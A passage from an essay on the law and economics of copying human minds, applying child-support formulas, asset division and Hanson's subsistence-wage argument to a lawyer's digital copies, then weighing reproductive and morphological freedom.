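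Most American states appear to avoid the choice by using the *income-shares* method. Consultants estimate what parents who live together spend on a child, and the guidelines divide this amount between separated parents in proportion to their incomes. The estimate counts only *marginal* spending, the extra that the couple spends because of the child. If their rent did not rise when the child was born, none of it counts, even though the child also needs housing.

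This can leave the child much poorer than the parent who pays. Under Arizona's 2004 schedule, a mother who lived with one child and earned $1,000 a month would get $781 from a father who earned $6,000. Her household would then be at 173% of the official poverty threshold and his at 668%. The method would disadvantage a copy less, because the copy doesn't share the lawyer's rent or heating. Its computer is an extra cost, so its marginal cost is nearly its full cost.

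Ellman and Ellman suggest that states should instead start from the purposes of support. They name three: protecting the child's well-being, making both parents contribute, and preventing a gross disparity between the child's standard of living and the paying parent's. They limit all three by what they call the *Earner's Priority Principle*, under which people may keep what they have earned unless there is a very good reason to take it.

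When the parent who lives with the child is not rich, they combine the first two purposes in a formula:

support = P(B − C) + P × M × C

P is the paying parent's share of the parents' total income, and C is the other parent's income. B is the household income above which more money does the child too little measurable good to justify forcing anyone to pay. M is the share of the household's spending due to the child. The first term raises the income of the child's household towards B, and the second repays the other parent for part of what the child costs.

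A copy needs no carer, so there is nobody to repay and the second term drops out. If the lawyer is the only person responsible, P is 1, and C becomes the copy's income. This leaves B − C, the gap between the chosen standard of living and what the copy earns.

B would have to be much lower for a copy. Ellman and Ellman assume, for discussion, that it lies above the median family income but no higher than the 75th percentile. The evidence for setting it that high concerns children's test scores, years of education and earnings as adults. The lawyer's copy already has a law school education, so its development can't justify paying it much more than a decent minimum. A better figure is the lower level that Ellman and Ellman call A, the cost of a minimum decent living, which they provisionally set at 150% of the poverty threshold.

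Suppose a decent minimum for a copy, including the cost of its computer, is $2,500 a month. A copy that earns $1,000 would get $1,500 in support. If the draftswoman and the firm were both responsible, they could split this in proportion to their incomes. If her monthly income were $10,000 and the firm's were $90,000, she would pay $150 and the firm would pay $1,350.

A rule that fills the gap between the copy's earnings and $2,500 a month would discourage the copy from working, because each dollar it earned below that amount would reduce its support by a dollar. This hardly matters for a seven-year-old, who isn't choosing between jobs, but it does for a copy that can earn as much as the person paying. If support fell by only 50 cents for each dollar earned, the copy would always gain by working, but the lawyer would still be paying something until it earned $5,000 a month.

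The third purpose, preventing a gross disparity, fits copies well. Ellman and Ellman suggest that a drop in living standards may hurt a child more if the child once lived in the richer parent's home and still visits it. The copy remembers living in the lawyer's house and may see it on every video call. They also think many people oppose higher payments because the other parent, who shares the child's standard of living, would benefit too. That objection doesn't apply to a copy, since only the copy benefits from money paid to it.

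The Earner's Priority Principle is harder to apply. It plainly protects what the lawyer earns after the scan, because the copy did none of that work. It much less clearly protects her earlier savings, because the copy remembers earning them too. If the copy has any claim to those savings, it is more like a business partner's claim than a child's. This is a reason to divide the savings but impose at most a modest duty to pay out of her salary.

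Setting support as a percentage of income also fails when there are many copies. According to Ellman and Ellman, Wisconsin charges a parent with one child 17% of income. If that rate applied separately to every copy, six copies would take 102% of the lawyer's income. A court would have to award each copy less, even though each would need as much electricity as a single copy does.

### How long

Child support in America usually ends when the child turns eighteen or finishes school, though some states extend it for students or for adults with severe disabilities. Age is a rough sign that a child can look after itself. A copy of a forty-year-old would already meet the age test, so a rule that followed child support literally would give it no support.

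Something else would have to set the end date. Support could last, for example, until the copy had earned $2,500 a month for three months in a row. This would protect an unlucky copy but reward one that put off looking for work. A fixed term of eight months would be harder to exploit, but it could run out before a copy that started in a recession found work.

The law would also have to say whether the eight months are counted by the calendar or by the time the copy experiences. If they are counted by the calendar, a copy running ten times as fast as the lawyer would have more than six years of its own time to find work, but it would use about ten times as much computing per calendar month. A copy running at a tenth of her speed would have about 24 days. Counting the time the copy experiences seems fairer for the job search, but landlords and electricity companies bill by the calendar.

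Some copies would need help for much longer. Rothblatt compares making a botched mindclone, one that couldn't be certified as human, to having a child, and thinks its maker would be responsible for its well-being until legal adulthood. But a copy with damaged memory or constant panic might never manage alone. The best comparison then is a disabled adult child, and the maker, who took the risk of a bad scan, should expect to pay for as long as the damage lasts. A copy started from a childhood backup would need support until it grew up.

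### Four forms of support

The smallest form of support is a minimum of computing and storage. The lawyer would keep her copy running at a reasonable speed and store its file safely if it chose to pause. The copy couldn't lose this support in a bad investment, and an employer couldn't bargain it away. But a copy with no money beyond this support couldn't pay for a court filing, a training course or a move to another server, and the lawyer would still control its power supply.

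Storage is the one part of this minimum that the public might provide for everyone. The 2014 blog post favours giving all citizens backups that aren't running, as far as society can afford them. Schwitzgebel also asks whether storing backups should be a public service, with subsidies for AI persons who can't afford it. Storage would protect a copy from being lost, but storage alone would be a poor substitute for support.

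Payments for a fixed term would give the copy more freedom. At $2,500 a month for eight months, they would cost the lawyer at most $20,000, and less if she could stop paying once the copy found work. If nine out of ten copies found a good job after a month and the tenth found nothing in all eight, the average cost would be $4,250 a copy.

The weakness of monthly payments is that people don't always make them. Ellman and Ellman cite figures showing that only 35.5% of poor American children living with single mothers received any child support in 2001, even after decades of federal efforts to improve collection. A missed payment harms a child, who at least still has a mother and a place to sleep. It could lead a copy's host to cut off the power, and the copy might then not be running when its complaint is heard.

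A one-off grant avoids this risk because the copy has the money on its first day. With $20,000 in its own account, it could choose its own host and would be unaffected if the lawyer went bankrupt in March. It would also have a good reason to find work quickly, since it could keep whatever it didn't spend. But the lawyer pays the full $20,000 for every copy, including the nine that would have needed only $2,500. A copy that lost the money in its first week would have no further claim, but a competent adult can fairly be expected to bear that risk, provided it still has a way to pause safely.

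Equal division is the most generous form of support if the lawyer is rich, and it rests on a different argument. In American community property states such as California, divorcing couples generally split what they earned during the marriage, and each keeps what they earn after separating. The lawyer's scan could be treated like a separation. She and the copy would divide what she owned at that moment, and each would keep what they earned afterward.

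Her husband's share would have to be left out. If the couple own a $400,000 house together, only her half, $200,000, could be divided, and the copy would get $100,000. Even then, the family might have to sell the house to pay, and the husband would have to move although he never agreed to that or to being scanned. Ellman and Ellman similarly point out that child support moves money between whole households, although the law largely ignores the other people who live in them.

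The argument for equal division also applies no matter who made the copy. If the copy owns half the savings because it remembers earning them, it owns half even when a thief starts it. A thief could then ruin the lawyer by running fifty copies of her, because dividing her $400,000 among 51 people would leave her with about $7,800. So either shared memories of earning don't create ownership by themselves, or the lawyer needs to be able to recover from the thief everything she loses. It seems better to limit equal division to people who chose to be copied, and to count their choice as part of the reason for it.

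### Dividing $400,000 among three copies

Equal division is also ambiguous when there are several copies. Suppose the lawyer has $400,000 and makes three copies. She might give each new copy half of what she has left, so that the copies get $200,000, $100,000 and $50,000 and she keeps $50,000. Or she might wait until all three exist and divide the money once, so that she and each copy have $100,000.

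| | Half of what remains, each time | One division into four |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Second copy | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Third copy | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| The lawyer | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Repeated halving gives the first copy four times as much as the third, though both methods sound like equal shares. This is plainly unfair if all the copies come from one scan and the technicians started them on different days. All three remember earning the same money, and the third gets less only because it spent longer in storage.

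Halving is easier to defend if the lawyer has a new scan made each year. The second copy then remembers giving $200,000 to the first and having $200,000 left. When it gets half of that, it has exactly as much as the woman it was just copied from. If she makes another copy the following year and drops to $50,000, that was her decision, and there is no obvious reason for the earlier copies to help pay for it.

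Someone who wanted four equal shares anyway would have to take money back from the earlier copies. The first copy would start with $200,000, fall to about $133,000 when the second appeared, and fall again to $100,000 with the third. It could hardly buy a computer or sign a lease if the lawyer could reduce its savings at any time by making another copy. She could avoid this by fixing the number of copies in advance and setting aside their shares before starting the first one.

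Who does the copying also matters. If the lawyer makes one copy, and she and the copy then make one copy each, halving leaves all four people with $100,000. The inequality in the table arises because the same person repeatedly gives away half of what she has left.

A sensible rule would therefore go by the date of the scan. Copies from the same scan would share equally in what the lawyer owned that day, even if they started running later. Suppose she had $100,000 five years ago and has since saved another $300,000. A copy from a five-year-old backup would remember earning only the $100,000, so it might claim half of that, $50,000, but would have no claim as an earner to the rest. The lawyer would still need to set aside a share for each copy she planned to start later, or she might have spent the money by then.

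Neither method protects copies of poor people. Suppose each copy needs $20,000 to get established. With repeated halving, the lawyer's fourth copy gets $25,000, but the fifth gets only $12,500. A single equal division supports more copies. The lawyer could make nineteen and leave all twenty people with $20,000 each, but a twentieth copy would leave everyone with less than they need.

Dividing savings also makes copying cheapest for the people whose copies would need the most help. The lawyer's first copy costs her $200,000 and her third $50,000, while someone with no savings pays nothing. A fixed grant has the opposite effect, since a person who doesn't have $20,000 can't make the copy. If the purpose is to prevent destitute copies, dividing savings is useful only in addition to a minimum that every maker has to provide. A rule could enforce that minimum by requiring the money before the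 copy is made, as a bond would.

### What cannot be divided

A court could quickly divide the lawyer's savings between her and her copy. Her husband, her daughter and her job would be harder to divide, and the copy would probably miss them more than the money.

Divorce courts often give an indivisible object to one person and something of equal value to the other. If the lawyer keeps a piano worth $10,000, the copy can have $10,000 more in cash. Ordinary couples can also trade, because one may love the piano and the other the dog, but the lawyer and her copy have the same attachments on the day of the scan. Their physical differences still give them different uses for things. Only the lawyer can sleep in the bedroom, for example, while a copy running on a server has more use for a computer.

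No such exchange can settle the marriage, because her husband isn't part of the estate. He promised to stay with one person, and both women now remember that promise. Copying can't oblige him to be married to both, and in most countries the law wouldn't let him. He might stay with the original, who still has a body, and he might want to keep talking to the copy as well. The choice is his, and the copy may lose a thirty-year marriage without having done anything wrong. Money could help the copy start again but couldn't make up for the loss. That is a reason to think carefully before making the copy, and perhaps to ask the husband first.

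The firm also has a say over the job, since it hired one lawyer and may not want two. But a job is easier to duplicate than a marriage, because the firm could hire the copy as well if it had enough work. The lawyer's licence to practise would be easier still to duplicate. It certifies that its holder knows the law and can be trusted with clients, and the regulator could issue a second one without taking anything from her. If the firm has only one post, the lawyer could keep it and pay the copy part of her salary for a few months, because she has been spared the job search that the copy now faces.

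Suppose she also has a six-year-old daughter. She and her copy both remember giving birth to the girl, and both want to put her to bed. Custody law in America starts from the best interests of the child, though Brinig says most decisions end up choosing between the adults' interests. A court that took the daughter's interests seriously would probably leave her at home with the parent who can hold her hand, and might allow the copy regular calls if the girl enjoyed them. It would be cruel to cut off the copy completely if the girl wanted to know it, but unfair to make her spend her weekends comforting a second mother.

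The copy's duties to the daughter are just as uncertain. Ellman and Ellman's second purpose, that each parent should contribute, suggests that the copy might owe child support for her, even while the lawyer is paying support to the copy. The psychologist John Protzko led a study of whether everyday obligations, such as repaying a debt, move with a mind that leaves its original body. UC Santa Barbara reports that the answer depends on who is asked. Copying is a harder case, because the lawyer's mind hasn't left her body and she can still pay. Copying her also doesn't make the daughter need a third income. If the lawyer died, however, the copy would have a much stronger reason to help, and few people who remembered raising a child would want to refuse.

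A person and their copy could share a name more easily than a daughter, since thousands of people share names already. But people with the same name don't share a passport number, a credit history or a list of former clients. Photographs may not distinguish the copies, though Rothblatt (2025) thinks that several revived versions of one person needn't look the same. The simplest solution is for the copy to get its own documents and add something to its name, while keeping the right to say truthfully where it learned its trade.

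The lawyer's reputation would still connect her to her copy. If the copy is brilliant in court, clients may want to hire her too, and they may doubt her if it misses a deadline. Brinig compares the relationship between parents and grown children to a franchise, in which separate businesses remain connected. The comparison fits two lawyers with the same training and nearly the same name even better, but a franchise has written rules about who may use the name and for what. The lawyer and her copy would need similar rules, preferably before clients began to confuse them.

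## What copying does to wages, and who pays for support

One copy of the lawyer would hardly affect what other contract lawyers earn, but a million copies would lower their pay because they would all compete for the same work. A grant that keeps a copy running while it looks for a good job is much less useful if there are no good jobs.

Robin Hanson argued in the magazine Extropy in 1994 that copying would push wages down close to the cost of staying alive, and that most people could still end up better off. He extended the argument in a 2016 book. A duty to support copies could keep wages higher than he expects, but only if the law also limits what a copy can sign away.

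### How far wages would fall

Hanson's own example is a contract lawyer who is already an emulation and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would start from scratch. The argument has five steps:

1. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, meaning that it is better for the copy to have existed than not.
2. She thinks so if the copy's wages, plus interest on its endowment, cover some minimum standard of living.
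3. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even start in debt. Somebody lends it the price of its computer and body, and it repays the loan out of its wages.
4. Every copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, which lowers the wage. While the wage stays above her minimum, she or one of her copies accepts the next offer.
5. Copying therefore continues until contract lawyers earn close to the lowest wage that any such person accepts.

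Most lawyers could refuse to be copied without changing the result, as in Bostrom and Shulman's warning about copying one willing person. Hanson's argument requires only a few lawyers to accept, as long as there are enough of them that they couldn't agree to keep wages up. Many lawyers would then lose their jobs even though more lawyers were working in total, and a large share of those still working would be copies of one woman.

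The lawyer might enjoy her copies' company or dislike competing with them, and Hanson lets both affect the income at which she agrees to be copied. But if there are 100,000 contract lawyers, one more barely lowers her pay, and the other lawyers bear nearly all of the loss. She would have more reason to limit copying if most of the 100,000 were her own copies. Hanson expects some copy families to decide centrally how many members to have, much as a software company controls the price of its product.

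Trades that no emulation has learned would be safe only for a while. If plumbers earn enough to cover a copy's minimum and its training, a lender can pay for copies to learn plumbing. Hanson thinks janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, because the first emulations would lack good bodies.

### Copies that start in debt

The second and third steps are easy to put in symbols. Suppose a copy earns a yearly wage w, needs m a year to live, including rent on its computer, and can borrow or invest at interest rate r. With an endowment E, it can pay its way indefinitely if

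w + rE ≥ m, or equivalently E ≥ (m − w)/r.

Suppose a copy's living costs are $40,000 a year and the interest rate is 5%. If its wage is $60,000, the lowest workable endowment is −$400,000, meaning the copy could start life with that much debt, pay $20,000 a year in interest and live on the rest. If its wage is $30,000, it falls $10,000 short every year and needs a grant of $200,000, whose interest covers the shortfall.

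A copy that owes the full $400,000 never reduces its debt. It pays interest for as long as it runs, possibly for centuries, and has nothing to spare if its rent goes up. If further copying lowers the wage to $41,000, the copy can pay only $1,000 of the $20,000 it owes each year, and the lender's claim is worth about $20,000. Lenders who expected this would lend much less, or take a share of the copy's wages instead of a fixed payment. Hanson allows for the second possibility in a note, saying that the loan might be more like a joint investment.

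He has suggested something similar for ordinary births. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he recalls proposing to pay women to have children instead of abortions and to collect taxes later, and says many people were indignant. Taxes usually fall when income does, though, so a tax would be easier on a child who grew up to earn little than a fixed debt would be on a copy who earned little.

### Selection for people who accept little

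Falling wages would also change who does the work, because fewer people would accept each further cut. Hanson expects selection for capable people who will work for little and who "value life even when life is hard". But he measures wages by output, not by the hour, so selection might favor fast workers rather than frugal ones. A lawyer who drafts twice as many contracts in a day can charge half as much for each and still earn the same for the day.

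In Hanson's account, lenders would speed this up by looking for the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, who are the likeliest to repay. He says somebody might also try to make people more pliable with drugs or torture, restarting the same mind after each attempt to see what worked. He doesn't advocate this, and he suspects people vary enough to make it unnecessary.

Hanson doubts that people's values would stop the decline in wages for long. He concedes that they could in principle, because few people who would make productive emulations today would work for subsistence wages. He compares copying with population growth among the Hutterites, an American religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. Such a group might eventually outnumber everyone else, but human generations are slow and children often reject their parents' values. A copy can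 work immediately and starts with exactly its originator's values, so a tiny minority who don't mind being poor could become the majority within a few years.

Hanson expects that, in the long run, selection will favour the families that get the best financial return on their copies. A family that makes copies merely because it likes having them grows quickly and then runs out of money, while one that is too reluctant to make them is soon outnumbered. The most successful families would give up "frills" that don't pay for themselves, but keep any leisure that makes them work better.

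### What *The Age of Em* changed

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, is more specific about how low wages would go. He expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities, once about 1,000 people's scans are competing for jobs and about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available. A copy earning a wage in that range would have between nothing and three-quarters of it left after paying the computer bill.

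In *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It), the economist Bryan Caplan quotes two assumptions behind Hanson's forecast, that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. He also quotes Hanson's prediction that intelligence and other talents would stop earning a premium, because the most talented worker would be as easy to copy as any other. Employers who now limit their use of lawyers because they are expensive would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

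Most copies in the book are also temporary. An emulation copies itself at the start of the working day, and the copy stops or retires by the end of it. Hanson calls these copies spurs and expects them to do most of the work. Permanent support makes little sense for a copy that will run for a day. Its upkeep, at $40,000 a year, comes to about $110, and it has more reason to care about what happens to it that evening than about who pays that amount.

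A copy could retire by running slowly, since the cost of its hardware is roughly proportional to its speed. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives an example in which running at normal speed costs $100 a year and a copy has saved only $10. At a return of 1%, its savings pay for a thousandth of normal speed forever, but it experiences only about a week every twenty years. It would also be vulnerable to events in a much faster civilization, which might have a war before the copy finished its first afternoon of retirement.

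The second assumption, that copies don't organise, led to a long argument in the comments on Overcoming Bias. Hanson thought the most productive families could earn more than bare subsistence, and had estimated that the surplus might buy a worker about an extra hour of leisure a day. A commenter disagreed, arguing that whenever computer time became available, many copies would offer everything they could earn for it, because the alternative was death. On this view, any copy earning more than the cost of its computer would lose its job to an otherwise identical copy that asked for a cent less.

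Someone, evidently Hanson himself, answered that copies would be bound by contracts with their families. The family pays for training and marketing in return for a share of each copy's wages, so a copy can't accept a job that pays only subsistence. Families without such contracts never recover their costs and go bankrupt. This explains why a family would want the contract but not why a desperate copy would keep to it, and the commenter pointed out that a single defector could start a cheaper family of its own. A defector might struggle at first, because employers would know the family's reputation but not the defector's. But it would have the same skills, and its reputation would improve with every job.

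Even if the contracts held, they might not help the copies much. If the family takes a tenth of the wages, and a copy needs $41,000 to cover its living costs and a small loan, the job has to pay about $45,600, and the extra $4,600 goes to the family. Hanson agreed that it isn't obvious how families would spend their surplus.

### What a support duty would do

A legal duty of support could raise wages in a similar way and leave the extra money with the copy. The numbers here are invented for illustration and are not Hanson's. Suppose making a copy costs $20,000 and the law also requires the maker to give the copy $100,000. Living costs are still $40,000 a year and the interest rate is still 5%.

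If the copy can pledge its income and property freely, it can sign the $100,000 back to its maker as soon as it receives it. A lawyer willing to work for bare living costs would agree to this. The maker has then spent a net $20,000 and needs a return of $1,000 a year, which the copy can pay out of any wage above $41,000. So copying continues until wages fall to $41,000, as it would without the duty.

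Forbidding the copy to give back the grant doesn't help if it can still pledge its wages to the maker. The grant earns $5,000 a year, so the copy needs only $35,000 of its wages to live on. The maker has now spent $120,000 and needs $6,000 a year, which is what a wage of $41,000 again leaves. The copy therefore lives no better than it would have without the grant, even though it owns the $100,000.

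Suppose instead that the law requires the copy to keep the grant's yield on top of its living costs, $45,000 a year in all. The maker still needs $6,000. The copy's income is its wage plus the $5,000 yield, so it can pay the maker enough only if its wage is at least $46,000. Below that wage, nobody can make a copy for profit.

| Rule | Maker really spends | Copy lives on | Copying stops at a wage of |
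|---|---|---|---|
| No duty of support | $20,000 | $40,000 | $41,000 |
| Grant that the copy may sign back | $20,000 | $40,000 | $41,000 |
| Grant it must keep, wages it may pledge | $120,000 | $40,000 | $41,000 |
| Grant's yield protected on top of living costs | $120,000 | $45,000 | $46,000 |

A support duty therefore raises copies' incomes only if their debts are also limited. Under the limit, a copy could still borrow for a course that raised its wage, by pledging whatever it earned above $45,000 and didn't already owe the maker. But it couldn't agree to give up any of its first $45,000 of income in exchange for being made.

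The protected grant would also strengthen the copy's bargaining position, because the copy could refuse a miserable job and live on the grant. If all its living costs are proportional to its speed, $5,000 a year would run it at one-eighth of normal speed without any job, though it would experience only six or seven weeks a year.

In general, a protected grant of G raises the lowest wage at which copying pays by rG, where r is the interest rate. Hanson expects this rate to rise if faster emulations can build up wealth faster. At 50%, copying would stop when wages fell below $50,000 without support, or below $100,000 with the protected grant. A law that fixed the grant in dollars could then prevent almost all copying, so it would be safer to fix the yearly income the grant provides.

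The duty also increases the reward for breaking the law. Someone who runs a hidden copy without a grant spends $20,000 to make it and $40,000 a year to keep it. If the copy does work worth $46,000 a year, the profit is $6,000 a year, a return of 30% instead of 5%.

### Who gains and who loses

In a note to the 1994 article, Hanson suggests a model in which output is roughly a product of powers of labour and other capital. The illustration below assumes that the power on labour is two-thirds and that the amount of capital and the technology stay the same. An eightfold increase in workers then halves the wage and quadruples total output. Suppose that lawyers earn $82,000 before any copying and that other capital, such as land and buildings, earns $41,000 per lawyer.

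| | Before copying | No effective support duty | Protected grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | $82,000 | $41,000 | $46,000 |
| Workers for each original worker | 1 | 8 | About 5.7 |
| Capital income for each original worker | $41,000 | $164,000 | About $130,000 |
| Income of an original worker with an equal share of capital | $123,000 | $205,000 | About $176,000 |
| Income of an original worker with no capital | $82,000 | $41,000 | $46,000 |

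Owners of capital gain most, because many more workers use the same land and buildings. Whoever formally funds the grant, these owners pay for much of the copies' support through higher wages and lower rents. *The Age of Em* predicts that wages will make up a larger share of world income than they do now, so owners might gain less than the table suggests.

Without an effective support duty, workers who own nothing but their skills lose half their income. The protected grant gives back only $5,000 of the $41,000 they lose, so it can't replace help for people whose jobs the copies take. But those workers and the copies share an interest in the grant.

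Originators do best at the start. While the wage is $60,000, the copy can carry a debt of $400,000 and costs only $20,000 to make, so the lawyer might sell the right to copy her for up to $380,000. Competition from equally good lawyers would eventually reduce her fee to nothing. Hanson thinks that if copying an existing emulation is much cheaper than scanning someone new, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost all jobs. Lenders also do best early on, if they recover their money before wages fall.

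The effect on the copies is harder to judge. Copies that would exist under either rule are $5,000 a year better off with the protected grant. But the grant also reduces the number of copies per original worker from seven to fewer than five, so about a third of the copies are never made. Those copies would have been poor, but their lives would have been worth living by the lawyer's own standard.

IMASBA argued on Overcoming Bias that people who never exist lose nothing. IMASBA also asked there why anyone who thinks more lives are better would leave their creation to private choice, or would let one emulation run at 1,000 times human speed on hardware that could run 1,000 people at normal speed. This is a good reply to someone who wants as many lives as possible, but a weaker one to the claim that people may create good lives if they want to. Under that claim, the missing third still matters,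 but mostly to the people who wanted to create those lives.

Hanson compares copying to parenthood. If a family chooses many poor copies over one rich one, he says, its members evidently prefer that, just as parents prefer the expense of children to a life of leisure. The lawyer's choice to make a poor copy while she stays rich is bad evidence of such a preference, for reasons already given. If a copy has lived on $40,000 for ten years and decides to make another on the same terms, its choice is better evidence, though selection may have favored copies inclined to choose that way.

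### Whether most people could be better off

The table supports part of Hanson's case. If everyone owned an equal share of capital, every original worker would gain, even though wages had halved. Hanson likewise argues that if most people who aren't emulations held a similar mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to emulations, their investments could more than make up for their lost wages. He advises people to save more, buy into mutual funds and, if they can, exchange part of their future wages for other assets. He would also rather tax copies than ban them.

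He says a large enough part of the emulations' wages would have to go towards repaying loans. That may be difficult once wages have fallen. In the illustration, a copy that earns $41,000 pays its lender only $1,000, about 2.4% of its wage. A protected grant raises the payment to $6,000, but only because the lender has to provide six times as much money. Most of the gains would have to come from owning land, hardware and companies, which many people don't own.

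Fast growth would make this less of a problem. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson estimated that an economy of emulations would double roughly every month. Savings that kept pace would grow from $50,000 to $3.2 million in six months, so even people with modest savings could stop working. In *The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, Caplan calls monthly doubling crazy and gives it at best a one-in-a-million chance even if emulations arrive. He expects land-use rules and shortages of raw materials to get in the way, and thinks such obstacles would multiply as growth sped up. Hanson replied that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry.

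If Caplan is right, copying would also be slower, because factories have to build the computers. Workers would have longer to adjust, but those without savings would no longer have an easy solution. They would fare worst if copies multiplied within months while everything else grew at today's pace. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes this danger from artificial workers in general. Adding workers lowers wages unless capital or technology grows enough to compensate, and software can multiply faster than most physical capital.

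Hanson's argument also assumes that emulations arrive before artificial intelligence can do most human work. That looks much less likely in 2026 than it did in 1994. If a program could draft contracts for less than it costs to run the lawyer's copy, the copy might earn nothing. It would then need an endowment of $800,000 to live on interest alone, and almost nobody could afford to make a copy responsibly.

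Owners would also have to hold on to their property. Caplan points out that emulations would live through many generations in a single human year. Even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, he puts the chance for the whole year at around 40%. Hanson hopes that shared courts, banks and friendships would protect humans, but he doesn't guarantee it. In 1994 he also warned that treating emulations as property, or taxing them especially heavily, would make revolt more likely. Treating copies decently might therefore be an inexpensive way for the owners of capital to protect it.

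### Whether subsistence lives are bad

Hanson points out that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived at about subsistence level. Caplan replies that no middle-class American would feel better on hearing that their child was going to live like that. Hanson answers that he was only pointing out something worth remembering, and that it isn't his job to make readers like the future. The lawyer's copy has even less reason to find the comparison comforting because, unlike a medieval peasant, it remembers earning $82,000.

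But a poor copy would live more comfortably than a poor peasant. *The Age of Em* describes people who needn't suffer hunger, sickness or pain and who spend their free time in beautiful virtual places. Bayesian Investor's review of the book, also titled *The Age of Em* (2016), suggests that one could equally well call them rich people with high living expenses. They would mainly be short of time, since Hanson expects them to work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience.

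Caplan doubts that the copies would be so comfortable, and asks why their creators wouldn't threaten them with hunger and pain to make them work harder. Hanson thinks threats work mainly for routine physical labour, and that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. He doubts that torture would make the world's few hundred most productive people more productive. Caplan thinks it would if they couldn't quit, and points to the Soviet scientists who built Stalin's nuclear weapons in fear of their lives. He adds that owners would know exactly how much a copy could do, so they could set harsh quotas without punishing many workers. Hanson's point about profits holds only if a free copy works as hard as a frightened one, so Caplan seems right that the right to leave matters more than the wage.

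Caplan and Alexander also worry about what kind of people the copies would be. In a list of criticisms on Econlib (2016), Caplan asks why employers wouldn't choose to copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson's book predicts instead that successful emulations would tend to be married, religious and extraverted, because such people are more productive.

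Alexander expects employers to go further and change the minds themselves. They could give every worker the equivalent of a perfectly targeted stimulant, or control the switch to its reward centre, so that it wanted to think only about work. He grants that everyone in such a world might be happy, as in *Brave New World*, but he sees almost no difference between it and a world in which machines trade with machines and nobody benefits.

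In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander, who has a demanding job and writes long essays in his spare time, is the kind of person an emulation economy would copy. He found it odd that such a man would see value only in leisure. He also thought mindless workers would do worse, because people work better after breaks, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love helps people form useful relationships. A commenter objected that anyone who made an emulation even slightly more efficient could license it to a whole industry, and that this would pay for much more tinkering.

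Hanson's reply is convincing about hard-working people, whose lives are plainly worth living, but less reassuring about people whose minds have been edited. He admits that he can't promise anything for the long term, and he doesn't address Alexander's worry about bosses who control their workers' reward centres. Such a boss could make a copy enjoy giving its money away, so a limit on debts would protect the copy only if the law also stopped it from doing that.

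## The freedom to copy oneself and the right not to be copied

A limit on copying might keep wages up and reduce the number of destitute copies, but it would stop people from doing something they may badly want to do. The lawyer might want a copy because she has no other way to leave a descendant, because she is afraid of dying, or because she has more work than she can finish. She might also think her mind is hers to do with as she likes. These reasons involve different freedoms, some of which apply to copying much better than others.

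### Copying as having a child

If making a copy is like having a child, as Hanson suggests, it might fall under *reproductive liberty*, the freedom to decide whether to have children. Lawyers and philosophers debated a similar question about human cloning after scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. A human clone would begin as a baby with the same nuclear DNA as an existing person, but with none of that person's memories.

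Robertson (2000), in *Why Human Reproductive Cloning Should Not in All Cases Be Prohibited*, defends cloning for some couples, provided that it first becomes safe:

1. People have a fundamental right to have biologically related children, and infertile couples who need medical help have it too.
2. Some couples lack healthy eggs or sperm, or risk passing on a serious disease, and cloning could give them a biologically related child.
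3. So the state may stop these couples from cloning only to prevent a compelling harm.

He doesn't extend the argument to couples who could have a healthy child without cloning. They would be claiming a right to choose their child's entire genome, and he thought it too early to decide whether anyone has that right.

Robertson had earlier been more doubtful, suggesting in a 1994 book that cloning may be too far from what people value about reproduction. *Is There a Right to Clone?*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, quotes the book and argues against such a right, pointing out that even the most technical fertility treatments mix genes to produce someone new, whereas cloning repeats a set of genes that somebody already has.

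The philosopher Dan Brock takes a middle position in *Cloning Human Beings*. He thinks a new method of reproduction can still serve people's interest in reproducing, so there is a presumption in favour of allowing it. But the presumption is strongest when someone has no other way to reproduce, and it weakens the more the choice determines what another person will be like.

The lawyer's case for making a copy is weak on both counts. She may well be able to have a child in the usual way, and she would be choosing far more than a genome, because the copy starts with her opinions, habits and bad memories. Robertson also reassured critics that infertile couples want a child related to them, not a replica of the infertile partner. The lawyer would get a replica rather than a child to carry, name or bring up, and the copy would not be genetically related to her because it has no DNA.

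An emulation has a better claim to copy itself, because it can't become pregnant and copying might be its only way to leave a descendant. But if programmers learned to make digital infants that grow up, it would have an alternative much closer to what most parents want. Even a good claim to make one copy wouldn't entitle it to make ten thousand. Bostrom and Shulman think freedom of reproduction would need adapting for minds with superhuman reproductive powers, much as campaign finance laws may restrict a billionaire's freedom of speech.

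### Control over one's own mind

Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, defends a right to modify oneself. He argues that people have a right to live and to seek happiness, which they can't do unless they are free to act. They can't be free if others control their bodies, so they have a right to their own bodies. Since some people's happiness depends on changing their bodies or brains, they also have a right to make those changes. This is a negative right, meaning that others must not interfere but don't have to help. For example, others may not stop Sandberg from turning his skin green, but they don't have to pay for it.

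This right would plausibly let the lawyer have her brain scanned, and perhaps let her replace it with a computer. But a copy run alongside her is somebody else, and running it doesn't change her own body or mind. Sandberg discusses only informed, consenting adults and sets "pre-persons" aside as a hard case. A copy that nobody has started yet is at best a pre-person.

One of his arguments even counts against unlimited copying. He says governments and large organisations have been responsible for the worst misuses of biomedicine because their mistakes affect all of society, while an individual's mistakes affect only that individual. But if the lawyer misjudges what it is like to be a copy and starts a thousand of them, her mistake affects a thousand people.

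Someone who believes that she and her copy are one person will disagree, because on that view a second instance is more like a second pair of hands. Most of the theories of identity discussed earlier reject that belief. Once the copy is running, though, it has the same right as she does, so the firm may not edit the copy's mind without the copy's agreement.

### Staying alive

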